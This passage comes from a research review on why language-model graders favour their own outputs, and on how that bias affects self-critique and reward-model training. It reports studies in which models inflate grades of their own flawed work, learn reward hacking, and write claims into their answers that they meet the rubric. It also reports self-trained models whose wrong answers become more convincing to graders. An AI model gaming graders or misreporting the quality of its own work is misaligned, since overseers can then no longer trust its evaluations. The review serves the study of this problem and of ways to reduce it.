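One of the study's examples shows how a familiar style could decide an open-ended comparison. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. Neither reply was wrong. GPT-4 preferred its own, but the human voter preferred the plain list.

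Awuni and colleagues studied newer models and measured how predictable replies from related models were to a grader. Graders gave the tokens in a related model's reply a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for an unrelated model's reply. Adjusting for this difference cut the odds ratio for favouring a related model from 1.35 to 1.12, a 61% drop on the study's logarithmic scale. The remaining preference was statistically significant.

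So predictability may account for much of the preference for related models, at least on open-ended prompts. But Awuni and colleagues don't treat the 61% as the share of the preference that predictability causes. Related models may have learned the same idea of a good reply, which would make a related model's reply easier to predict and more appealing. The study also measured only the first 400 characters of each reply.

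Pombal and colleagues found little sign that perplexity explains self-preference on rubrics. If it did, a grader should be equally lenient towards its own and other models' failures when both are equally predictable. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to each grader, the self-to-others ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though it was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. A grader's own answers could still be the most predictable ones in that quarter, so the comparison doesn't strictly match answers on predictability.

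Chae and colleagues argue that the lack of self-preference in their blind story-ingredient test is also evidence against familiarity as the cause. But the study didn't measure perplexity. All the models chose from the same sentences, and the graders saw them in random order, so a model may not have found its own selections any easier to predict.

Familiarity should matter most on open-ended tasks, where there may be no mistake to outweigh a pleasing style. On code, a grader that detects a bug has a good reason to reject the program, however familiar it looks. If it misses the bug, style can still affect the verdict.

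### Repeating the same mistake

A grader that has to solve the problem again may repeat its own mistake and so pass the wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests the broader idea that graders favour models that think like them. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are often right, so the paper measures how much they agree beyond that:

$$\kappa = \frac{a_{\text{obs}} - a_{\text{exp}}}{1 - a_{\text{exp}}}.$$

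Here $a_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models choose the same option, and $a_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so. The paper calculates both from the probabilities the models give to the options. Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 36% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 5%, so they would agree on about 41%. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is about 0.49. A value of 0 means that they agree only as often as unrelated models would.

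The experiment used 8,707 difficult exam questions. Each model answered them once as multiple choice, to measure similarity, and once in its own words. Nine graders then marked the free answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the answer key. Graders passed more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models are also more similar to good graders, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy.

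For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the grader reversed their order.

The main weakness is that these marks include deserved passes as well as undeserved ones, and models with similar reasoning may also have similar writing styles. Other studies partly address this. Lu and colleagues found the same link with similarity when they counted only wrong answers. In the medical image study by Jin and colleagues, models that answered a question again usually repeated their error or made a compatible one.

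Mahbub and Feng tried to separate the effects of belief and style by having each grader rewrite its rival's correct answer, so that both answers were in the grader's style. If self-preference came only from style, it should have fallen. Instead, the graders backed their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the difference in style was gone, the graders chose the answer they agreed with. But the rewriting could also explain the result, because a model that believes an answer is wrong may weaken the case for it.

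In a further test, the explanations were swapped, so that the grader's wrong choice came with the rival's explanation and the rival's right choice came with the grader's. The three stronger models then moved towards the right choice, so a familiar explanation could outweigh their earlier belief. The two weaker models became less accurate, apparently because the rival's explanation made their own wrong choice more convincing. Style and belief therefore both seem to matter, to degrees that vary by model.

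Shared mistakes lead to self-preference only if a grader shares more mistakes with itself than with other models. Some mistakes are common to all graders. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's answer had failed, so that any pass was a mistake. Five graders from different families agreed more often than chance would predict on which failures to pass. Their agreement was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mistakes like these make a grader lenient towards every model, so they would not widen the gap between the scores it gives its own work and those it gives others'.

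This account predicts that, among verifiable tasks, self-preference is strongest where checking an answer means solving the problem again, such as judging a program by reading it or checking the answer to a factual question. It predicts less on Sudoku, where a grader can check one rule at a time. On an essay, it predicts leniency mainly towards factual errors. A grader may also share the writer's beliefs about what a good essay needs, but these beliefs are hard to distinguish from a taste for a certain style.

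Repeated mistakes don't explain all the self-preference on verifiable tasks. In Roytburg and colleagues' control, the three largest graders favoured their own version of a wrong answer more often than another model's version of it.

### Finding the answer in its own turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied whether the same text appeared in a user's message or a model's reply. In the baseline, the text was part of the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn version, it appeared as the model's last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the text and rated it within a single reply.

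To test how models judge code correctness, Khullar and colleagues had them write patches for real software bugs and rate each patch from 0 to 10. The software's own tests determined which patches worked. The probability that a random working patch got a higher rating than a random failing one was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. Out of 100 such pairs, the grader would get about 1 wrong in the baseline and 11 wrong in the same-turn version.

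Separation between good and bad patches fell because ratings of the bad ones rose more. The code was the same, so its quality and style can't explain this. The result fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models change an answer less often when they can see that they gave it.

For code written by another model, separation stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the code as the grader's own, so placing text in the grader's turn wasn't enough to cause the bias here. Khullar and colleagues think the grader also has to recognise the code in some way. Alternatively, the grader may have to share the mistake in the code, in which case seeing the code in its own turn would make it less likely to check again.

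According to the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the grader throughout this comparison, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 grading its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 grading GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the two conditions differed in which model graded the code as well as in whether the grader had written it. Across a wider set of pairings, ratings rose most when models graded their own patches, which supports the main finding. Models also tended to rate risky actions as safer when the conversation presented those actions as their own.

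The results for multiple-choice questions and essays were weaker and less consistent. In the multiple-choice test, models rated every option, chose one and then rated them all again. They tended to raise the rating of the option they had chosen, though not every model did. In the essay test, ten models rated how harmful a text was on a scale from 0 to 10. When the conversation presented the text as theirs, only three became more lenient on average, by 0.10 to 0.74 points. The other seven became stricter, by up to 2.42 points. Averaged across all ten, the ratings became about half a point stricter.

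These results aren't a fair test of whether the bias is stronger on verifiable tasks, though they might suggest it. The models had written the patches but not the essays, and in the code experiment the bias disappeared when the text came from elsewhere. The essay ratings also concerned harmfulness rather than quality, and a model may be more cautious about harmful text if it identifies the text as its own.

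Khullar and colleagues ran one open-ended test with the models' own writing, in which models wrote short stories about moral dilemmas and rated their harmfulness. As with code, the shift towards leniency tended to be largest when a model rated its own story. But these ratings also concerned harmfulness and had no answer key, so we can't compare the size of the effect with the fall from 0.99 to 0.89. For a fair comparison, models would need to write programs and essays, rate the quality of each, and see every text in both kinds of turn.

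A model may favour an answer because it appears in the model's own turn, which implies that the model wrote it. This can't explain self-preference in blind grading, where the answer never appears in the grader's own turn. In self-critique, it could affect grading on both verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning holds that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can find reasons that seem to justify them. If this applies to models, the effect should be larger on essays, and on programs whose faults the grader can't detect, than on programs whose faults it can.

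### Being told who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote a text had little effect. They showed models the same insecure patches in the user's turn and varied only the stated author. Average risk ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale. Putting a model's own patch in its own turn changed the ratings much more.

Chae and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They took 40 story selections by each of ten graders and paired each one with another model's selection that the grader had rated about equally in the blind test. They then labelled each selection as either the grader's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when labelled as the grader's own than when labelled as another model's. Who had really made the selection made no clear difference.

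All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how they departed from their blind scores. Six raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" selections, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but the others more.

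The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because the shifts they found are similar in size. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues call the effect weak because implied authorship had a much larger effect, while Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 ratings, enough to detect a small shift reliably. A model may also give less weight to a user's claim about authorship than to a conversation in which the text appears as its own reply.

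Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on 90 research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and also raised scores for novelty and excitement, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

These results show that information about authorship can change a grade, which supports the recognition account in one respect. They don't show that graders get that information from the text itself, which blind self-preference would require. Chae and colleagues tested no verifiable tasks, and Khullar and colleagues tested how the stated author affected ratings of security risk, so neither study shows whether author labels affect grades more for essays than for programs.

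### Matching the causes to the tasks

No single cause explains all the results. Repeated mistakes best explain why Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on code than on HealthBench, and why so much of it remained on exam questions after the control for weak grading. They don't explain why Gemma-2-9B favoured its own chat answers but not its own maths or code. A preference for familiar style explains that result better, although the model's chat answers may also have been better than the substitutes used in the control. If both causes contribute, a model that repeats its mistakes but only weakly prefers its own style would favour itself more on code than on essays, while a model with the opposite tendencies would show more self-preference on essays.

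| Cause | Prediction for verifiable tasks | Prediction for open-ended tasks | Observed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Some self-preference, if the answer has a recognisable style | More, because longer prose gives more to recognise | Poor fit: the link with claimed authorship was strongest on code |
| Familiarity | Little where mistakes are easy to see | More, because style can decide the grade | Partial fit: it fits the preference for relatives' chat replies, but self-preference on code remained among the most predictable answers |
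| Repeated mistakes | A lot where checking means solving again, and less on Sudoku | Mainly in facts and logic | Good fit for code, exam questions and medical pictures, but not for Gemma's preference on chat |
| Implied authorship | None in blind grading, but some in self-critique | The same, possibly with a larger effect | Clear on code and mixed on essays, with no fair comparison of the two |

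## Self-grades in self-critique and reward models

A model's leniency towards its own work does harm only when the grade affects something, such as whether the model revises a draft or what it learns to write in training.

### Drafting, criticising and revising

In early work on self-critique, people graded the answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a model wrote critiques of answers to help people find flaws. With the critiques, people found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, and rated the answers lower. A lenient critic does limited harm in this setup because a person can still find the flaws it missed.

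Later systems did not involve a person. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that revising sometimes lowered their accuracy. As in the earlier puzzle and planning experiments, leniency can't explain the drops, because a model that approved every draft would leave its accuracy unchanged.

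*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the grades models gave their own output over ten rounds of revision. (Xu and Zhu's team is not the one that studied résumés.) Each model wrote a draft, listed its faults and revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. The study defines bias as the model's average score for its own output minus the true score.

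One task was translation into English from Yoruba and three other languages with little training data. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 5 points deducted for each major error and 1 for each minor error. For three models, a human annotator scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the revisions and 50 from after them. The table shows how many points each model overrated its translations by.

| Model | First draft | After ten rounds |
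|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations had not measurably improved. In one example, the source describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 revised the translation twice but changed little besides phrases, such as "at this point" to "presently". The annotator gave both the first and last versions −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

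Some of this growth would occur with any imprecise grader. Suppose a model's scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it scores 32 equally good translations and keeps the highest-scoring one, that score will be about 10 points too high, because the model has picked a translation it overrated. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found such a pattern when models chose among their own candidates. Llama 2 7B overrated its translation by 8.8 points with one candidate and by 20.9 with 32. Keeping a revision only when its score rises can have the same effect over successive rounds, but this effect doesn't explain why the models overrated their first drafts.

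Another test came closer to measuring self-preference. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations from a separate translation system, then rewrote them in their own words. The rewrites were worse, but the models treated them as improvements.

Bias also grew on two tasks with an answer key. In one, the model had to write a text containing all of about 30 given words, which a program can check by searching for each word. GPT-4 did this in about 40% of first drafts and GPT-3.5 Turbo in about 2%. GPT-4 was more biased at first, because it struggled to notice the few words it had left out. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias rose sharply once about 20% of its texts were complete. Models can therefore be lenient even when the criterion leaves no room for interpretation.

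Bias also rose in competition maths, the other task with an answer key. The translation scale spans 25 points and the other two scales span 1, so the results don't show which kind of task had the larger bias.

### Errors that models fix only in someone else's text

A model may also fail to correct an error that it is able to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. The "blind spot" is

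$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. For example, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 90.6% of simple errors in the user's message but only 46.2% of those in its own reply, which gives a blind spot of 49%.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. It was generally small in reasoning models, and some were slightly better at fixing errors in their own replies.

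The blind spot may not come from favouritism. Tsui found that the training examples for ordinary chat models almost never contain words such as "wait" or "hold on", while those for reasoning models contain many. A model that has rarely seen a writer stop and correct a mistake may carry on after making one. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models could often find the error when prompted to look. An explicit request for criticism might have a similar effect, which would make the blind spot smaller in ordinary self-critique.

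Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own. When Tsui put models' own errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so presenting the errors as someone else's didn't help with the rest. This fits the explanation that a model often misses a mistake because it would make the same one again. Tsui used only questions with right answers and didn't compare them with essays.

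### From grade to reward

When a grade serves as a reward, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model grades its own answers. Its scores determine which answer in each pair is preferred and which is rejected. Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the updated model repeats the process. The model became better at following instructions and at grading, although according to the paper, the improvement will probably level off.

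On verifiable tasks, the reward can come from a program rather than an AI grader. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model being trained can still learn to exploit weak tests.

For open-ended work, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a medical question has one criterion of each kind. An answer that recommends the right dose (essential) and adds a useful detail (optional), but doesn't explain the choice of dose (important), gets 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. An exact-answer reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

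Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, so the model did not grade itself. Compared with a reward based on a single score from 1 to 10, their best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results, so part of that gain could come from Qwen learning to produce answers that this particular grader scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of improvement because those questions have an answer key.

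### Four answers and their average

Gunjal and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt. If the scores are $S_1, \dots, S_G$, answer $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The table applies the formula to four answers from one model.

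| Case | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One good answer, graded correctly | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| The same, with 0.2 added to every score | 1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| The same, with one bad answer wrongly passed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Four bad answers, graded correctly | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Four bad answers, one wrongly passed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

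Adding 0.2 to every score changes nothing, because the average rises by 0.2 too. A uniform bonus for a model's own work therefore cancels. (The exception is when scores have a ceiling. If they stop at 1, a bonus of 0.3 turns 0.9 and 0.7 into a tie.)

When the grader wrongly passes one bad answer, training reinforces that answer as much as the good one, whose advantage drops from 1.73 to 1. The effect is worse on a problem the model can't solve. If the grader correctly fails all four answers, the model learns nothing from them, but a single false pass gives a wrong answer the full advantage of 1.73.

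When a model is trained on its own grades, the harm comes from grading some of its answers more leniently than others. How it grades other models' answers makes no difference. For example, a grader that passes 60% of all wrong answers, regardless of which model wrote them, has no self-preference, but it gives the model as many undeserved rewards in training as a grader that passes 60% of its own wrong answers and 10% of other models'.

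With pass-or-fail verdicts, leniency is uneven unless the grader passes everything. In the rubric study, GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failed unit tests, so if it graded itself in training, only some of its broken programs would get undeserved credit. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better, but they have not tested this.

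False passes do less damage if they are random, because over many prompts they don't consistently favour any one kind of answer. They do more if the passed answers share something that the model can learn to produce, such as a confident tone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the grader's score accordingly:

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

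where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the deserved reward, $B$ is the effect of the grader's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise in the average $B$ during training. A constant bonus would make $B$ larger from the start but would not make it grow.

### Models trained on their own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how a self-grade can fail as a reward on a verifiable task. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems and graded them without seeing the answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had passed to those it had failed. On 1,319 other problems, the share of its own answers that it passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In one of the three runs, its overestimation rate rose from 65% to 91%.

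In a control, the reward came from the answer key and everything else stayed the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the model did not become more lenient. The self-grades therefore caused the inflation.

But most of it may not be self-preference, because other graders also passed the new wrong answers. The table shows how often each grader passed the wrong answers.

| Grader | Before training | After one round |
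|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

The rate rose by 20 to 26 points for the Qwen models, compared with 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. So the model seems to have learned to write wrong answers that are more convincing in general, and especially to its own family. But Gemma's rate had less room to rise, so the comparison between families is less certain.

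The low accuracy was partly artificial, because Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to leave plenty of wrong answers. In the notation used earlier for verifier gain, with accuracy $a$, a share $t$ of right answers passed and an overestimation rate $f$, the difference between the pass rate and accuracy is

$$(1-a)f - a(1-t).$$

This difference can't exceed $1-a$, so an accurate model has little room to inflate its grades. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy, and the difference after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where it started at 89%, the model slightly underrated itself. Training on a task with low accuracy doesn't always inflate grades either. When Gemma 3 12B trained on its own verdicts, its grades became inflated in only three of five runs.

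In a test on programming problems, with reasoning allowed and no training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them by reading them. With a single program per problem, its pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points. Choosing a program it had passed from among the 16 widened the gap to 59 points but raised the true success rate only from 27% to 29%.

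*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem when the reward depends on the model's confidence. A confident mistake gets a high reward, which makes the model more likely to repeat it and therefore even more confident in it.

However, self-grading can work well on an open-ended task. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, using its own verdicts on the doctors' criteria as the reward. Its score on 1,000 harder conversations, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.500, compared with 0.462 for GPT-5. The model didn't become a worse grader during training, as measured by its agreement with doctors.

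Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 0.288, almost twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. Kimi K2, an unrelated model, gave them 0.250, so most of Qwen's leniency probably wasn't specific to its own work. The training still succeeded, as expected if the leniency was fairly uniform, because comparing each score with the group average would then cancel most of it.

Ye and colleagues compared this with training that used a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as the grader. The model trained that way reached 0.446. Both versions relied on Qwen's judgment, so the comparison doesn't show how well an outside grader would have worked. *Grad2Reward* (2026) did test outside graders. On four open-ended benchmarks, its small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned almost as well from its own verdicts as from those of much larger models.

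Self-grading therefore failed on school maths and worked on medical advice, the reverse of what you would expect from the labels "verifiable" and "open-ended". This is probably because the doctors had already divided the medical task into about 11 criteria per answer, many of which a grader can check by reading. Nobody had done this for the maths problems, so the grader had to solve them again or trust what it read. But the studies also differ in model size, training method and starting accuracy, and Ye and colleagues tested only HealthBench.

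### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

GPT-4.1 scored Qwen's medical answers with the same kind of rubric that Qwen had trained on, so the gain to 0.500 may overstate the improvement. Ye and colleagues found that the answers covered more but became longer and less clear.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways rubric-based training can go wrong: the grader may pass criteria that stronger graders reject, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something important. A trained model beat its original version when strong graders used the rubric, but lost when graders of the same class compared the answers without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised long-windedness, factual drift and irrelevance. A stronger grader reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

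Self-preference belongs to the first kind of failure. A perfectly impartial grader would still reward a model for exploiting gaps in the rubric.

Models can also learn to include praise for their answers in the answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model's responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the user had asked for was missing. After 600 training steps, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41% of groups. The rubric score has no effect on training in those groups, because every answer's score equals the group's average.

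To detect this drift, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same answers with two graders every 20 training steps, using the grader that supplies the reward and a stronger one from another model family. A growing difference between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the first grader. The second grader can also be wrong, so the difference is only an estimate of reward hacking.

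### Combining exact checks with rubrics

Developers can use exact checks to reward answers to closed problems and rubrics for open questions. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which this combination did better than either method alone. Rubrics can also help in maths by penalising faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models on both maths and chat. Training first on exact checks of maths answers and then on a separate reward model's scores for chat gave 83.2% on MATH500, the best result among its models of that size, and 80.3 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. Using the reward model for both kinds of prompt at once gave 78.6% and 76.6. So learning from graded chat doesn't have to undo what a model learned from exact checks. The grades came from a separate model, so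 the study doesn't show whether the same holds for self-grades.

Both kinds of check can also apply to one answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each criterion as verifiable or "fuzzy". A program checks the verifiable ones, such as whether the answer gives a specific time. A language model judges the rest, so self-preference can affect only the fuzzy criteria.

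When a task has an answer key, researchers can also train a model to grade its own answers. In *FABSVer* (2026), a model solves a maths problem and says whether its solution is right. It earns the highest reward only if the solution is right and the verdict is correct, but a correct verdict on a wrong solution still earns 0.25. This rewards the model for identifying its mistakes, but essays have no exact key for checking the verdict.

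### When answers from several models compete

If a grader adds the same bonus to all its own answers, the bonus cancels only if the grader wrote every answer in the group. Suppose a group contains two answers by the grader that deserve 0.6 and two by another model that deserve 0.7. The grader's answers should have an advantage of −1 and the other model's +1. If the grader adds 0.2 to its own answers, they score 0.8 and the advantages swap, so training encourages the worse answers. The bonus can also make a bad draft pass when self-critique uses a fixed pass mark, even if no other model is involved.

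Even when a grader isn't one of the competitors, it can favour models that learned from its writing, a bias called "preference leakage". In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students' answers to new questions.

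The leakage score compares two teachers. For each student, it measures the percentage by which the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeds the average of the win rates from both teachers. The score is the mean of the two students' percentages. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher's student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, that would mean each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. This doesn't prove that those two are impartial, because two teachers with the same tastes would agree even if both were biased.

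The closer the relationship between the grader and the model that wrote the training answers, the higher the score tended to be:

| Relationship between grader and writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer learned from the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage also increased with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, and even a small share produced some. The score fell to 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers for DPO instead of writing answers for the student to copy. A grader's preferences therefore seem to pass to a student more strongly through the answers the grader writes than through its verdicts, at least after this amount of training.

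The teachers were no better than chance at recognising their students' writing. Yet a simple classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer in 82% of cases, so the students had picked up distinctive features. Removing differences in style or format reduced leakage for the pairs of teachers where it had been highest. Both results suggest that a grader can favour a familiar style without recognising its source.

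Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on programming and writing, which fits the idea that style has more influence when several answers are acceptable. Li and colleagues measured which answers the graders preferred without checking whether the answers were right, so their programming results don't show whether the graders were passing more broken code.

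## Ways to reduce self-preference, by type of task

A remedy can make a grader better at spotting mistakes in anyone's work, or it can make the grader treat its own work more like other models' work. With either change, a model accepts fewer bad answers when it grades itself. But a grader that gets better at spotting mistakes can still be more lenient towards itself than towards others, and much of the disagreement about remedies comes from this difference between detecting mistakes and grading evenly.

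### Reasoning before the verdict

In their main experiments, Chen, Wei and colleagues had each grader answer with a single letter. They then let five of the graders reason step by step before answering, usually for 100 to 500 tokens. They also tested five distilled models, versions of Llama and Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. The table gives the average harmful propensity, the rate at which graders chose their own wrong answer over a right one.

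| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning (distilled models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 52% | 32% | 11% |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% |

Some pairings of grader and opponent include only a handful of questions, but the effect of short reasoning doesn't depend on them. Against GPT-4o, which is the strongest opponent and so probably has the most questions, the rate fell for all five graders on all three tasks. The last column is weaker evidence because the distilled models were grading their own answers, which contained different mistakes.

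Reasoning helped least on MMLU, probably because working through a solution can expose a wrong step but won't correct a wrong fact the model has learned.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with the same five graders and their control for weak grading. Each cell below gives the average percentage of votes for the grader's own wrong answers, then the percentage points left after subtracting its votes for other models' wrong answers.

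| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 37.8 → 2.1 | 36.9 → 8.5 |
| MBPP+ | 30.9 → 4.8 | 28.7 → 2.1 |
| MMLU | 56.3 → 12.8 | 60.2 → 2.7 |

With reasoning, the uncorrected votes on MMLU rose for four of the five graders, but the remainder fell for all five. The paper's description of self-preference on MMLU as rising with reasoning is therefore true only of the uncorrected votes. On maths, the remainder rose for three graders, including Qwen2.5-14B, which went from −2.8 points to 18.4. Some of these changes may not be due to reasoning, because the versions with and without it used very different numbers of wrong answers (on MMLU, 58 to 145 per grader without reasoning and 591 to 887 with it).

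The two studies also disagree about the uncorrected votes, which fell sharply in the original experiment but hardly at all in the retest. Chen and colleagues counted verdicts while Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities, and the samples differed, but these differences may not explain the whole disagreement.

Pombal and colleagues varied how much two graders reasoned on IFEval, whose criteria a program can check. GPT-5's self-to-others ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71, with intervals too wide to show a trend. Claude Sonnet's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and 1.55 to 1.63 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Reasoning therefore seems to have made Claude Sonnet favour itself, even though its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

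A grader can become more accurate and more biased at the same time. At the default setting, Sonnet passed 36% of its own failures and 37% of other families' failures. Suppose reasoning cut these rates to 16% and 10% (invented figures). Sonnet would pass fewer than half as many of its own failures as before, but the ratio of the first rate to the second would rise from about 1 to 1.6, because reasoning helped it more with other models' mistakes than with its own.

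Khullar and colleagues studied a different bias, which arises when a text appears in the model's own turn. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the security risk of code using different budgets for hidden reasoning, and the budget had no consistent effect on the bias. More reasoning doesn't remove the cue that the model wrote the code. The test also compared different amounts of reasoning, whereas Chen and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, and introducing a little reasoning may matter more than adding to it.

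These results are mostly compatible if reasoning helps graders find mistakes but doesn't reliably make them as strict with their own answers as with others'. All four tests covered verifiable tasks or code. On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, Yang, Hu and colleagues found that asking for an explanation first sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. An essay may contain no mistakes to find, and a grader can easily produce reasoning that supports the answer it already favored.

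### Panels of graders

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single grader with a "jury" of different models. If one of five graders wrote the answer being graded, its vote changes the majority decision only when the other four are evenly split.

Suppose each of the four outside graders passes a bad answer 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the model that wrote the answer passes it 40% of the time. The outside graders split evenly in about 15% of cases, so the model's vote decides the result in those cases. The panel passes 8.9% of the model's bad answers, compared with 5.8% if the model were as strict as the other graders. This reduces a 20-point bias to about 3 points. Real graders share mistakes, so a real panel gets less protection from its size than this example suggests.

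Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of the largest model from each of five families on two benchmarks with objective criteria. The table shows each member's self-to-others ratio when it graded alone, followed by the panel's ratio on that member's answers.

| Member | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 → 1.08 | 1.03 → 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.34 → 0.48 |
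| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 → 1.19 | 0.83 → 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 → 1.10 | 20.15 → 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.98 → 0.99 | 1.78 → 1.29 |

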